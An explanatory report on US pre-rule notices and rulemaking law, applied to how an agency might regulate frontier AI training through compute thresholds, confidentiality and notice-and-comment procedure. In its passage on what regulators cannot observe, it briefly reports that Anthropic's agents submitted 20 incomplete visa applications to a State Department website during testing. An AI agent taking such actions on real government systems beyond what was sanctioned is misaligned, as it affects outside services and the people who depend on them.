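# Pre-rulemaking consultation on frontier AI training

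## What a pre-rule notice is and how a US rule is made

A pre-rule notice is a public document in which a government agency asks for facts, cost figures or opinions before proposing a rule. US agencies publish these notices in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and anyone may respond. The notice imposes no duty on the companies it concerns, and the agency remains largely free to propose a rule or stop.

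Agencies have published notices of this kind for decades, on subjects from air pollution to telephone networks. Interest in using one for AI arises because governments want to regulate the training of the largest models, but a handful of companies hold most of the information regulators would need. Some people want an agency to ask for information before drafting a rule. Others doubt that companies will volunteer the facts that matter and want the law to require reports. Still others think AI develops too fast for either approach and want agencies to act without a public notice. Judging between these positions requires knowing when such a notice comes in the rulemaking process and what a regulator of AI training would ask about.

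### The steps in making a rule

A federal rule starts with a statute, because agencies have no general power to make law and Congress has to delegate it to them. An agency that wanted to regulate AI training would therefore have to point to an existing law that covers it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes how Congress can write a broad definition into a statute and let an agency issue a more detailed one, which the agency can revise faster than Congress can amend a law. The agency's definition can clarify the statutory one but generally cannot override it, and it is open to legal challenges that a statute would not face.

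Once it has legal authority, the agency may publish a pre-rule notice or go straight to drafting the rule. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which governs most rulemaking, does not require a pre-rule notice. A few other statutes do, including the one that governs the Federal Trade Commission's rules on unfair and deceptive practices.

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) reviews significant advance notices and draft rules before agencies publish them, under Executive Order 12866 of 1993. OMB has ten working days to review an advance notice and 90 calendar days, which it can extend, to review a proposed or final rule. In February 2025 President Trump expanded the review to cover independent commissions, which were previously exempt.

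The agency next publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking, or NPRM, which must cite its legal authority and set out the terms of the rule or the issues involved. In practice, the agency includes the full draft text, a long explanation and, for a major rule, an estimate of costs and benefits. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment. The agency must consider the comments and respond to the significant points when it issues the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days after publication.

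An agency that has good cause, or that works under an exemption, can issue an interim final rule without proposing it first, and take comments afterwards. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued one in November 2026 on remote access to advanced AI chips through data centers in third countries.

Anyone harmed by a rule can usually sue. The court asks whether the agency stayed within its statute and gave adequate reasons. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to consider cost when deciding whether regulating power plants was "appropriate and necessary". Courts have since given agencies less leeway. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Under the major questions doctrine, courts also expect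 clear permission from Congress for rules of great economic or political significance. *Legal Considerations* lists both changes among the obstacles to updating a definition of frontier models quickly.

The Justice Department's attempt to rewrite its rules on lobbyists for foreign governments is an example of this sequence. According to Mondaq's *Final Rules (Finally)?*, the department asked for initial comments in late 2021, issued draft rules in late 2024 and closed comments on the draft in early 2025. In its 2026 list of planned rules, the department said it was still considering a final rule that would adopt many of the draft's proposals and drop others.

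### Requests, inquiries and advance notices

Three kinds of document can open the process, and they differ mainly in how close the agency has come to a rule.

A request for information (RFI) is the loosest kind of pre-rule notice. Any agency can issue one without having a rule in mind. In January 2026, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an RFI about the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. The Federal Register lists the document, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), under general notices rather than proposed rules. An agency can also use an RFI to look for rules to remove. The White House's science office used one in September 2025 to ask about regulatory reform on AI (Federal Register, 2025).

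A notice of inquiry (NOI), used chiefly by the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), opens a formal fact-finding proceeding. According to the glossary in the FCC's *Unified Agenda of Major and Other Significant Proceedings* (2026), the commission gives a matter a docket number once it has issued either a notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM) or an NOI. Comments on an NOI therefore go into a numbered file that the commission can draw on if it later proposes a rule.

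An inquiry can still be very vague. In a recent one about state and local rules that delay construction of wired networks, the FCC also asked whether it should eventually look at state laws that "govern or limit uses of AI". Trade associations welcomed the question. Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026) reports that attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia objected, saying the commission had never before claimed such reach. In reply comments on the California Attorney General's website, a group of states added that the single paragraph on AI gave no meaningful notice of which state laws were at risk. That complaint is fair if the FCC means to act on the answers, but the paragraph is ordinary as an exploratory question.

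The advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM) is the pre-rule notice closest to a rule. In it, an agency announces that it is considering regulation on a stated subject and asks whether and how to regulate, often giving options to compare. The Federal Register prints ANPRMs under "Proposed Rules", usually with a regulation identifier number that lets readers follow the rulemaking through later stages.

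Agencies use the labels loosely, and some notices are titled simply "request for comment". A notice's text is a better guide than its title to how far the agency has got in the rulemaking process.

### The EPA's advance notice of 2018

EPA's *Increasing Consistency and Transparency in Considering Costs and Benefits* (2018) is a good example of a pre-rule notice because it has all the usual parts and fills only five pages of the Federal Register (June 13, 2018). Its summary ends with the sentence that defines this kind of notice: "This ANPRM does not propose any regulatory requirements."

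The notice grew out of an April 2017 request in which EPA asked the public which of its regulations it should repeal, replace or modify. EPA received more than 460,000 comments, and many companies complained about how it counted costs. One complaint was about rules that cut several pollutants at once. If EPA divided a control's cost by the total reduction across all the pollutants, the control could look cheap even if it would have looked expensive for each pollutant separately. Another complaint was about side benefits. In EPA's 2012 rule on mercury from power plants, the benefits that the agency could price from cutting mercury were well below the rule's cost. Total benefits exceeded the cost because the same controls also reduced fine particles in the air.

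EPA grouped its questions under three topics: the nature of the problem, possible remedies, and whether a regulation was the right way to address it. Some questions were open-ended, such as what increased consistency would look like, while others were close to drafting choices. For example, EPA asked whether it should adopt uniform definitions of words like "cost" and "reasonable", and whether those definitions should apply within one program, within one statute, or across all programs and statutes. It asked how a general rule should weigh side benefits, and whether new regulations should include a plan for checking their actual costs later. It also asked whether guidance might be enough without a regulation.

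The public had 30 days to comment on the notice, until July 13, 2018. EPA wanted specific examples tied to specific provisions, with citations or data. Commenters could not edit or withdraw a submission, and the agency might publish anything it received, so it told people not to send confidential business information electronically and referred them to separate instructions for such material. A company whose best evidence is its own confidential accounts has to follow those instructions or leave the evidence out.

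EPA sent the notice to OMB for review because it raised novel legal or policy issues. The agency said the other statutes and orders that normally govern rulemaking did not apply because it was not proposing or imposing anything, and that it would address them if it went on to make a rule.

EPA went on to propose a narrower rule, covering only the Clean Air Act, in June 2020 and made it final that December. The agency rescinded it in May 2021, under the next administration.

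In the notice, EPA acknowledged that its legal power to collect information from industry varies by statute, and that it sometimes chooses not to use that power, to spare companies the expense. In those cases it relies on public data or what companies volunteer, or goes without the information. An agency new to AI training would begin with far less information than EPA, which had by then regulated its industries for nearly half a century.

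### Frontier training runs and compute thresholds

The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. Engineers train a model by feeding it text, having it predict each next token (a fragment of a word), measuring the error, and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce it. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. Later phases include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards success. A training run can use tens of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. A frontier run is one at or near the largest scale yet attempted.

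The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For the main phase of training, engineers use a simple approximation:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model takes roughly six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token of text, two to predict the token and four to work out the correction. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those active parameters count. Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

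One can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve, and the length of the run. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second perform about 10^26 operations in 60 days at 40 percent of peak speed. An outsider may be able to guess the number of chips from purchases or from a building's power supply. The achieved speed, the length of the run and the share of the building used for it are much harder to guess, and the result is proportional to each of them.

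Laws use these totals as thresholds because more training computation tends to produce a more capable model. *Legal Considerations* adds that the totals are measurable and that a developer can estimate them before the run starts, and so learn early whether a duty will apply.

The compute thresholds differ in both size and legal effect. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a provisional reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The reporting requirement applied to a general-purpose model if and only if it crossed the threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above 10^25 are covered, but the European Commission can also designate a model below that level. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a US House bill whose text Representative Lori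 Trahan's office posted in July, returns to 10^26. Its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has only "initiated the training" of such a model, so duties could apply before there is a finished model to examine.

Any such number is a weak measure because it uses computation as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. As methods improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed threshold begins to miss models it was meant to cover. California's legislature tried two corrections in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. An early version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version replaced that clause with a condition that training cost more than $100 million, as assessed by the developer, which narrowed the category.

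An outside agency cannot observe what a developer spent on a training run, since list prices for computing leave out private discounts, staff and failed attempts. It also cannot see when a run begins or how much computation the run has used so far. The developer runs most of the safety tests and decides which results to publish, unless a law or contract provides otherwise. The agency may also not learn of incidents during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes one that *The New York Times* had revealed, in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August 2026.

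Internal use may be the least visible of all. A company can use a new model for its own research, including designing the next model, long before it releases anything. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed requiring firms to disclose this use (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

### Whether a federal notice on frontier training exists

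As of December 2026, no federal agency appears to have published an advance notice of proposed rulemaking (ANPRM) specifically on frontier training runs. Web and news searches found none, though a full check of the official record would be stronger evidence.

That record consists of the Federal Register and the Unified Agenda, the government's list of rules in preparation, which has a category for the pre-rule stage. The White House normally issues the agenda twice a year, but Mondaq's *OMB Releases 2026 Unified Agenda Of Regulatory Actions* notes that there was only one edition for 2026 and cautions that the agenda's dates are aspirational. That edition came out on July 3, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *2026 Unified Regulatory Agenda*, so it would not show anything an agency began planning in the autumn.

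A search for "artificial intelligence" alone could also miss a relevant notice. In September 2026 President Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead wherever the law allows, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The BIS announcement on remote access to chips already uses the new term.

Several federal actions come close to a pre-rule notice on frontier AI training. The Commerce Department proposed a reporting rule for advanced models in BIS's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), but that was a full NPRM. In December 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr announced that the commission would open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models (Roy, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*, 2025), but there is no clear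 sign that it has done so.

The administration has done much of its work on frontier models without a public notice. A federal framework for these models existed by October 2026, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called it a de facto licensing system. The government had not released the framework's text, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is also considering mandatory reporting by AI developers. Trump set it up on October 4 and gave it 120 days, so its recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. By then a new Congress will be sitting, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear how that Congress would approach AI.

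## What a pre-rule notice commits an agency to

If a federal agency published a notice on frontier training, it would not be legally required to regulate. It could drop the subject later, though it might have to give a reason. It would still have to publish a full proposal before making most kinds of rule, however thorough the notice was. The notice itself would create a few duties, mostly concerning White House review and the handling of companies' submissions. The practical commitments can matter more than the legal ones, because companies plan around what an agency says it is considering.

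### Suing over the notice

*An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (Shedd and Cole, 2025) explains that courts can review an agency's procedure as well as its authority and reasons. In most cases, though, they will review only final action. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), an action is final if it completes the agency's decision-making and either settles someone's rights or duties or has legal consequences. A document containing only questions meets neither condition.

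Even a full proposed rule generally can't be challenged in court until it is final. In 2014 EPA proposed limits on carbon dioxide from existing power plants, and a coal company and 12 states sued before the rule was final. They argued that they were already spending money to prepare for the rule, and that EPA had said repeatedly and without qualification that it had the power to issue it. A frontier developer might try the same arguments. Brett Kavanaugh (2015), then a judge on the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to agency rules, rejected both in *Murray Energy Corp. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. He wrote that courts had never treated the cost of preparing for a proposed rule as a reason to review it, and that an agency's view of its own authority imposes no obligations until the agency issues a rule. Judge Henderson agreed with the result but thought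 the court had the power to step in early in an extraordinary case.

A 2019 decision of the same court involved something closer to an advance notice. EPA had announced that it would reconsider its greenhouse gas standards for cars and conduct a rulemaking that might change them. States, environmental groups and industry representatives sued, and Judge Rogers dismissed the case because the announcement was not final action.

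### Whether a court can make the agency continue

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires agencies to conclude matters that people bring to them "within a reasonable time", and it lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed". The leading case on delay involves a notice of inquiry.

In 1979 consumer groups asked the FCC to decide whether AT&T had earned more than its permitted ten percent return the year before, and to order relief for customers if it had. The commission answered with a notice of inquiry that October. The comments were in by the end of the year, and the FCC then did nothing for almost five years. It told a congressional committee chairman to expect a staff recommendation in the fall of 1981, and later in the summer of 1984, and missed both dates. Judge Harry Edwards (1984), in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, drew six considerations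 from earlier cases, now known as the TRAC factors:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable in the statute, or another sign of the pace Congress expected, can give that rule its content.
3. Delay is harder to excuse when human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider what speeding up one matter would do to the agency's other priorities.
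5. It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. The agency need not have acted in bad faith for a delay to be unreasonable.

Edwards did not apply them to the FCC, which had already promised to act. The court kept control of the case and ordered the commission to supply dates within 30 days and progress reports every 60 days after that.

The factors give an agency plenty of room to delay. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call them malleable and increasingly ineffective, and propose a more structured test. *Agency Delay* defends judicial caution, arguing that even decades of delay may be reasonable if the agency lacks the resources for everything Congress has assigned it, since a court order to speed up one task takes staff from another.

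A court would probably never apply the factors to a notice on AI training. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), environmental groups sued to make the Bureau of Land Management protect land in Utah from off-road vehicles. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous court that judges can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take. A footnote adds that delay cannot be unreasonable if the action was never required. The groups had also relied on the bureau's land use plans, in which it promised more than an agency does in an advance notice. The court replied that a statement of what an agency means to do, if funds and priorities allow, is generally not a binding commitment.

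Congress could change this by writing a deadline into a statute. Scalia's example was a 1996 telecommunications law that gave the FCC six months to issue certain regulations. A court could have enforced that deadline but not dictated the content of the regulations. If a frontier AI statute told an agency to set a reporting threshold within a year, a developer or an advocacy group with standing could sue over a missed deadline, but not to obtain a particular threshold.

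A previous court order can also create a duty. The D.C. Circuit (2008) granted a telephone company's second request for an order against the FCC, six years after the court had sent a rule back for the commission to state the rule's legal basis.

The APA also lets any interested person petition an agency for a rule, and the agency must eventually grant or deny the petition. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, though it described such review as highly deferential. A petition on frontier training could therefore force the agency to reply, whereas a notice the agency issued on its own initiative could not.

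### What an agency owes if it withdraws

An agency can formally end a rulemaking without taking comments first, though people can challenge that decision. The APA requires notice and comment to repeal an existing rule, but Gordon (2022) points out in *Understanding DC Circ.'s Agency Rule Withdrawal Debate* that an agency can withdraw a proposed or draft rule without them. The agency may still have to explain its decision.

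The clearest precedent concerns a full proposal. In 1989 the Mine Safety and Health Administration proposed exposure limits for more than 600 substances that might be found in mines. It finished one part of the rule in 1994 and withdrew the rest in 2002. It said that its priorities had changed, that a court had struck down another agency's similar rule, and that the comments were over 12 years old. The miners' union sued. In *United Mine Workers of America v. United States Department of Labor* (2004), Chief Judge Douglas Ginsburg held that the proposal had not obliged the agency to adopt any rule, and that courts defer more to a withdrawal than to a new rule. He still found the explanation inadequate. Citing changed priorities only restated the decision to withdraw, and the age of the record was a reason to update it. The agency had also failed to explain why the other court's decision ruled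 out a narrower approach. Ginsburg sent the matter back for the agency to either continue the rulemaking or properly explain why it would not.

The law on advance notices is less settled. On January 19, 1981, the day before President Reagan took office, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration asked for comments on fuel economy standards for 1985 and later. It withdrew the notice three months later, saying that buyers already wanted efficient cars and manufacturers were responding. In the D.C. Circuit's *Center for Auto Safety v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1983), the majority said that courts can usually review a decision to end a rulemaking, and it treated the withdrawal of the advance notice the same way. It then dismissed the case as premature. The statute required only 18 months' warning before a stricter standard took effect, so the agency still had time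 to change its mind for the model years in dispute. Judge MacKinnon would have held that the withdrawal was wholly within the agency's discretion.

On the majority's reasoning, a lawsuit over a withdrawn AI notice would probably fail unless a statute set a date after which the agency could no longer act. Without such a deadline, the agency can always say that it may return to the subject. Agencies seem comfortable giving short explanations. In April 2025 the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2025) withdrew a 2021 advance notice about permits for the accidental killing of migratory birds and explained why in one sentence on its website, citing an Interior Secretary's order on energy. An agency takes even less risk by letting a notice lapse without an announcement, because opponents can then claim only delay, and *Norton* blocks most such claims.

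### Why a full proposal is still necessary

Section 553 of the APA requires a notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM) for most binding rules. The D.C. Circuit (2025) dates the start of rulemaking from that notice. Open Casebook's *Rulemaking (APA Section 553)* notes that agencies often spend years studying a problem and consulting people before issuing one. An advance notice comes during that earlier period and can shape the eventual proposal, but it does not count as the proposal itself.

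The statute allows an NPRM to describe only the issues involved, so a very detailed advance notice might qualify as one. But an advance notice normally disclaims any proposal, as EPA's did in 2018, so readers cannot tell what the agency intends to do.

The Commerce Department lost a case on roughly this point. In 2008 it withdrew a regulation that limited how it calculated duties on imports sold at unfairly low prices. It had twice asked the public for comments on the general subject, and the government argued that those requests gave enough notice. In *Mid Continent Nail Corporation v. US* (2017), the appeals court for trade cases disagreed, because neither request had raised the possibility of withdrawing the regulation. The regulation therefore stayed in force, and when Commerce applied it to an importer of steel nails from the United Arab Emirates, the importer owed nothing.

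An agency can change a rule after proposing it, but the final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the people it affects should have been able to foresee the change and comment on it. Two decisions listed in Midpage's summary of *Mid Continent Nail Corporation v. United States* illustrate this limit. In *Long Island Care at Home v. Coke* (2007), the Labor Department had proposed to extend wage protections to certain home-care workers and then decided against it. The Supreme Court found this foreseeable because an agency may always decide not to do what it has proposed. In *CSX Transportation v. Surface Transportation Board* (2009), the board had proposed that parties to rail-rate disputes use one year of data, but its final rule gave them four. The D.C. Circuit struck down that part of the rule because nothing in the proposal had suggested it.

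Courts compare the final rule with the NPRM. An idea that appeared only in the advance notice normally does not count as notice, so an agency that wants to keep an option open should repeat it in the NPRM. The agency also cannot rely on a commenter having suggested the idea, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983) that notice must come from the agency itself.

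The duty to answer significant comments also arises at the proposal stage, according to *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021) from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Comments on an advance notice carry no guarantee of a response. A company that sent useful cost figures at the early stage would be wise to send them again when the rule is proposed.

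### White House review and the Paperwork Reduction Act

OMB's review under Executive Order 12866 covers notices of inquiry and advance notices that the agency expects to lead to a rule. A notice on frontier training would almost certainly count as significant because it would raise novel legal or policy issues, the same reason EPA's 2018 notice did. A request for information that is not expected to lead to a rule may fall outside the order, though an agency may still consult OMB.

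The February 2025 order that extended this review to independent commissions also requires executive branch staff to follow the President's and the Attorney General's interpretations of the law. An FCC notice that claimed authority over AI training would therefore have to be consistent with the administration's view of the Communications Act. These orders concern internal management, and a company generally cannot sue over OMB's poor review of a notice or its failure to review one.

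The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to get OMB approval before it asks ten or more people or companies the same questions. Approval involves two rounds of public notice and often takes months. OMB's regulations exempt a general request for comments in the Federal Register if commenters don't have to supply specific information about themselves, beyond their identity, for the agency to consider their comments fully.

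Sending a questionnaire only to the handful of frontier developers may not exempt an agency from the act, because the regulations presume that questions addressed to all or most of an industry reach at least ten respondents. The agency could try to rebut that presumption, but a public notice avoids the problem.

ACUS's *Early Input on Regulatory Alternatives* (2021) warns that asking for views early may trigger procedural requirements, such as those in the Federal Advisory Committee Act. An agency that set up a group of developers to give it collective advice might have to charter the group, balance its membership and open its meetings to the public. Publishing a notice that anyone can answer does not create an advisory committee.

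### Confidential answers and disclosed data

A frontier developer's most useful answers would be about chip counts, the cost of training runs, safety test results and plans for the next model. Before the developer sent any of that to the government, its lawyers would ask whether a competitor could get it under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA).

FOIA exempts confidential commercial information from disclosure. Courts used to require proof that disclosure would probably cause substantial competitive harm, but the Supreme Court dropped that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). Information now qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court did not decide whether the assurance is required, so an agency that wants candid answers should include an assurance of privacy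 in the notice and provide a separate channel for confidential material.

The protection has limits. A company that has already published a figure cannot call it confidential. A 2016 amendment to FOIA also requires the agency to foresee harm from disclosure before withholding a record, and judges have differed on what that means for business information. The exemption does not let an agency withhold anything from Congress. However, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to release trade secrets without legal authority.

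Confidentiality becomes harder to maintain if the agency goes on to make a rule. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), EPA set emission limits for cement plants using test data that it did not disclose in time for the industry to comment. The D.C. Circuit held that an agency cannot base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. The court applied the principle again in *American Radio Relay League v. FCC* (2008), after the FCC released redacted staff studies. Kavanaugh wrote separately that the doctrine has no basis in the text of the APA, so a Supreme Court that reads the act literally may reject it.

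This duty applies to the proposal, not the advance notice, but it affects how the agency can use the answers. If three developers confidentially report what it costs to test a model before release, and the agency uses those figures to justify its rule, it would have to publish enough for others to check the estimate. Agencies often use averages or ranges for this, but with only three companies, each could subtract its own figure and learn a good deal about the other two. ACUS suggests that agencies describe the source of a proposed alternative as, say, an industry representative, but in an industry this small, that may not do much to hide the source's identity.

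### Officials who have already taken a side

Opponents of a rule rarely succeed in arguing that an agency's early statements show it has already decided. In the late 1970s, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considered restricting television advertising to children. A district court barred the FTC's chairman, Michael Pertschuk, from the proceeding because he had publicly criticized such advertising. In *Association of National Advertisers v. FTC* (1979), the D.C. Circuit reversed, holding that a court should disqualify an official from rulemaking only on a clear and convincing showing that the official has an "unalterably closed mind" on matters critical to the outcome.

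Without such a showing, an official who had said in a speech that frontier training needs a license could therefore take part in writing the rule. Edwards cited the same decision for the high bar litigants face when they ask a court to intervene before an agency has finished.

### When a statute requires an advance notice

The children's advertising dispute helped to produce the best-known exception to optional advance notices. In 1980 Congress amended the FTC Act to require the commission to publish one before proposing a rule on unfair or deceptive practices. The notice must describe the subject, the commission's objectives and the alternatives under consideration. The FTC must send the notice to its oversight committees in Congress, and must also send them the proposed rule 30 days before publishing it. It can propose the rule only if it has reason to believe that the practice is prevalent.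 If it skipped the advance notice, a company could ask a court to set aside the final rule. These requirements do not apply when the FTC works under a statute with ordinary APA procedures, such as the children's online privacy law.

A 2015 transportation law imposes a similar duty for truck and bus safety rules. Before proposing a major rule, the regulator must issue an advance notice or negotiate the text with affected groups, unless it finds good cause to do neither. But Congress dropped compulsory advance notices for appliance efficiency standards in 2007 and made them optional for consumer product safety rules in 2008.

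Whether a frontier AI rule needs an advance notice thus depends on which agency writes it and under which statute. BIS did not need one for its 2024 reporting rule and went straight to an NPRM. The FTC would have to publish an advance notice before proposing a rule that treated a developer's misleading safety claims as a deceptive practice.

### Practical commitments

The *Murray Energy* opinion concedes that sensible organizations change their behavior and spend money because of rules they expect. A developer that reads a notice about a 10^26 threshold may start building a compliance team or plan a training run just below it. Those costs don't entitle the developer to sue, but it has reason to complain if the agency changes direction.

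Once an agency has named 10^26, commenters are likely to argue for a higher or lower number and may spend little time on whether computation is the right measure. An undecided agency could describe several kinds of test and put a figure on each.

An agency's non-binding statements can still matter in court. When Ginsburg faulted the mine safety agency, he cited its 1996 Unified Agenda entry, where it had said it was exploring a phased rule. He also noted that it had not addressed data from a professional body of hygienists that the union thought would have helped. Neither the entry nor the data obliged the agency to regulate, but both made its explanation look incomplete. Mining companies went to court over something even more preliminary after the same agency abandoned a stated intention to propose a change to its diesel exhaust standard. Judge Rogers (2010) decided that case for the D.C.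 Circuit.

Comments on an AI notice could be used in the same way. If four developers said a 10^26 threshold would be cheap to comply with, and the agency later rejected it as too expensive, supporters of the lower threshold would quote those comments.

### A compute threshold through three stages

Suppose an agency has clear statutory authority to require reports from frontier developers and to decide which companies count. In an advance notice, it asks whether the duty should begin at 10^26 operations. One developer has just finished a run of 1.2 × 10^26, the size of the trillion-parameter example in the previous section. That developer has no obligations under the notice and nothing to challenge in court.

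After reading the comments, the agency proposes 10^27. At the chip speeds used earlier, a run that large would occupy about 500,000 chips for 60 days, so the proposed rule would no longer cover the developer. The agency can make this change because an NPRM does not have to follow from the advance notice. It still needs a reasoned case for 10^27, and it would be prudent to explain why it rejected 10^26, since comments supporting that figure are already on file.

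The final rule then drops the computation threshold and covers any company that trains AI models and has annual revenue above $500 million. A large retailer that trains small models to forecast demand now has to file reports. The retailer could not have known from a proposal about 10^27 operations that it should comment, and a court would probably find that the rule is not a logical outgrowth of the proposal. The retailer would still have to show that the error mattered, which it could do by describing the objections it would have raised. Advocacy groups might sue as well, because a start-up with little revenue could now train a model with more than 10^27 operations without reporting it.

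The agency would have a stronger case if it kept the 10^27 threshold and added a revenue condition. Every company subject to the rule would have known from the proposal that it might be covered, because an added condition can only shrink the group. *Legal Considerations* notes this about the cost condition in California's SB 1047. Groups that wanted start-ups to report could still object that they had no warning of the change, and the outcome would depend on the proposal's wording.

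Asking about revenue in the advance notice would not help the agency much if the proposal then left it out, because readers could reasonably conclude that the agency had considered the idea and rejected it. To keep the option, the agency should have described a revenue test in the NPRM, with a figure, and asked for comments on it. If it thought of the test only afterwards, it could publish a supplemental proposal, which would require another comment period and possibly another OMB review.

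## The case for asking before proposing a rule

The agency in the last example thought of a revenue test only after it had published a proposal, so it had to hold another round of comments. People who favor asking first say that agencies cause this problem by proposing a rule too early. By the time an agency publishes an NPRM, it has chosen a way of regulating and its staff have spent months defending the design to their own lawyers and economists, so a comment letter is unlikely to make them start again. The logical outgrowth test gives them another reason to keep changes small. On this view, comments on a proposal mostly adjust details, so an agency that wants to know whether it has the right kind of rule must ask before it proposes one.

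The case for asking first is strongest where the agency knows little. An agency drafting a rule on frontier training would have to guess what a safety test costs, how long a training run can be paused and when a company starts using a new model internally. Asking questions commits the agency to much less, because it would have to publicly defend or withdraw any guesses it put in a notice of proposed rulemaking (NPRM).

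According to a statement at a U.S. Senate hearing during the 2019–2020 Congress, advance notices are important tools, and agencies typically do a good deal of work before they formally engage the public. The Progressive Policy Institute (2024) argued that a flawed process leads to flawed rules, and helped develop a bill, the Regulatory Early Notice and Engagement Act, to open the rulemaking process sooner. The bill lapsed at the end of the Congress in which it was introduced.

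### What officials say and what they publish

ACUS commissioned a study to find out whether agencies settle the main choices early. In *Developing Regulatory Alternatives through Early Input*, Carrigan and Shapiro (2021) examined 25 rules, each expected to affect the economy by roughly $100 million a year or more. Thirteen came from the last two years of the Obama administration and 12 from the first Trump administration. For each rule, they looked for the proposal, the final rule and the economic analysis published with each, and recorded how many alternatives the agency discussed and whether it mentioned talking to outsiders. An "alternative" could be a different kind of rule or a stricter or looser limit.

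They also interviewed nine current or former officials from the departments of Transportation, Labor, Energy, Agriculture, and Health and Human Services. They promised the officials confidentiality and did not ask about specific rules, because some rules were still the subject of legal or policy decisions.

The documents and the interviews differed sharply. Carrigan and Shapiro gave each document one point for a substantive discussion of alternatives and half a point for a superficial one. Across the sample, the proposals scored 9.5 points and the economic analyses 14.5. Many documents offered only three options: the agency's preferred one, no rule at all, and something unreasonably strict. Officials recognized this pattern and called it the "Goldilocks" approach. In The Regulatory Review's *Increasing Early, Transparent Consideration of Regulatory Alternatives*, Carrigan and Shapiro add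 that such weak options can make the agency's choice look like the only workable one.

The officials, however, said that their agencies almost always considered real alternatives, that most of these came from outsiders, and that the discussion happened well before the notice of proposed rulemaking. When a commenter suggested a different approach after that, the agency had usually already considered and rejected it. The officials recalled many comments that had changed a final rule, but said that comments rarely introduced a fundamentally different way of regulating.

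They also said early input was most valuable when an agency was regulating an area for the first time, or when the subject was technically complex or involved a technology the agency did not understand well. One official said that complex rules require an ANPRM, so that the agency can find out whether a proposal is needed and what it should contain. Early input was worth much less for routine updates to an existing rule, and a rule on frontier training would be far from a routine update.

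Carrigan and Shapiro single out only one of the 25 rules, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's January 2017 limits on workers' exposure to beryllium, a light metal whose dust damages the lungs. The agency considered more alternatives for this rule than any other agency in the sample did for theirs. A 1996 law requires it to show its plans to small businesses before proposing a rule that would affect them significantly, and the researchers doubt that this was a coincidence. The case is suggestive, but it is only one case, and the law requires the agency to show its plans early only to small businesses.

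The study is limited evidence for early consultation. Nine officials gave a flattering account of their own agencies' habits. The researchers could not match what they heard to the rules they had read, and did not compare the quality of rules made with and without early input. The interviews support the claim about timing fairly well, since the officials had no obvious reason to play down the effect of the formal comment period, the part of the process the law requires.

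The study also supports early consultation more clearly than it supports publishing a notice. Several of the officials relied on meetings, and one agency met with industry and consumer groups every month. If a few meetings with developers would produce the same information, an agency might reasonably skip the notice.

One reason to publish anyway is that private conversations with officials can influence rules. *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying* (Yackee 2011) examined 19 rules at seven federal transportation agencies, comparing a telephone survey of interested parties with the agencies' documents. It found that these conversations sometimes changed the content of rules, even after accounting for formal comments and other public participation. It also found suggestive evidence that they helped to get some rules withdrawn. After an NPRM, many departments largely block private contacts or require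 officials to put a summary in the public file. Few such restrictions apply beforehand, so people without access may never learn what an agency heard.

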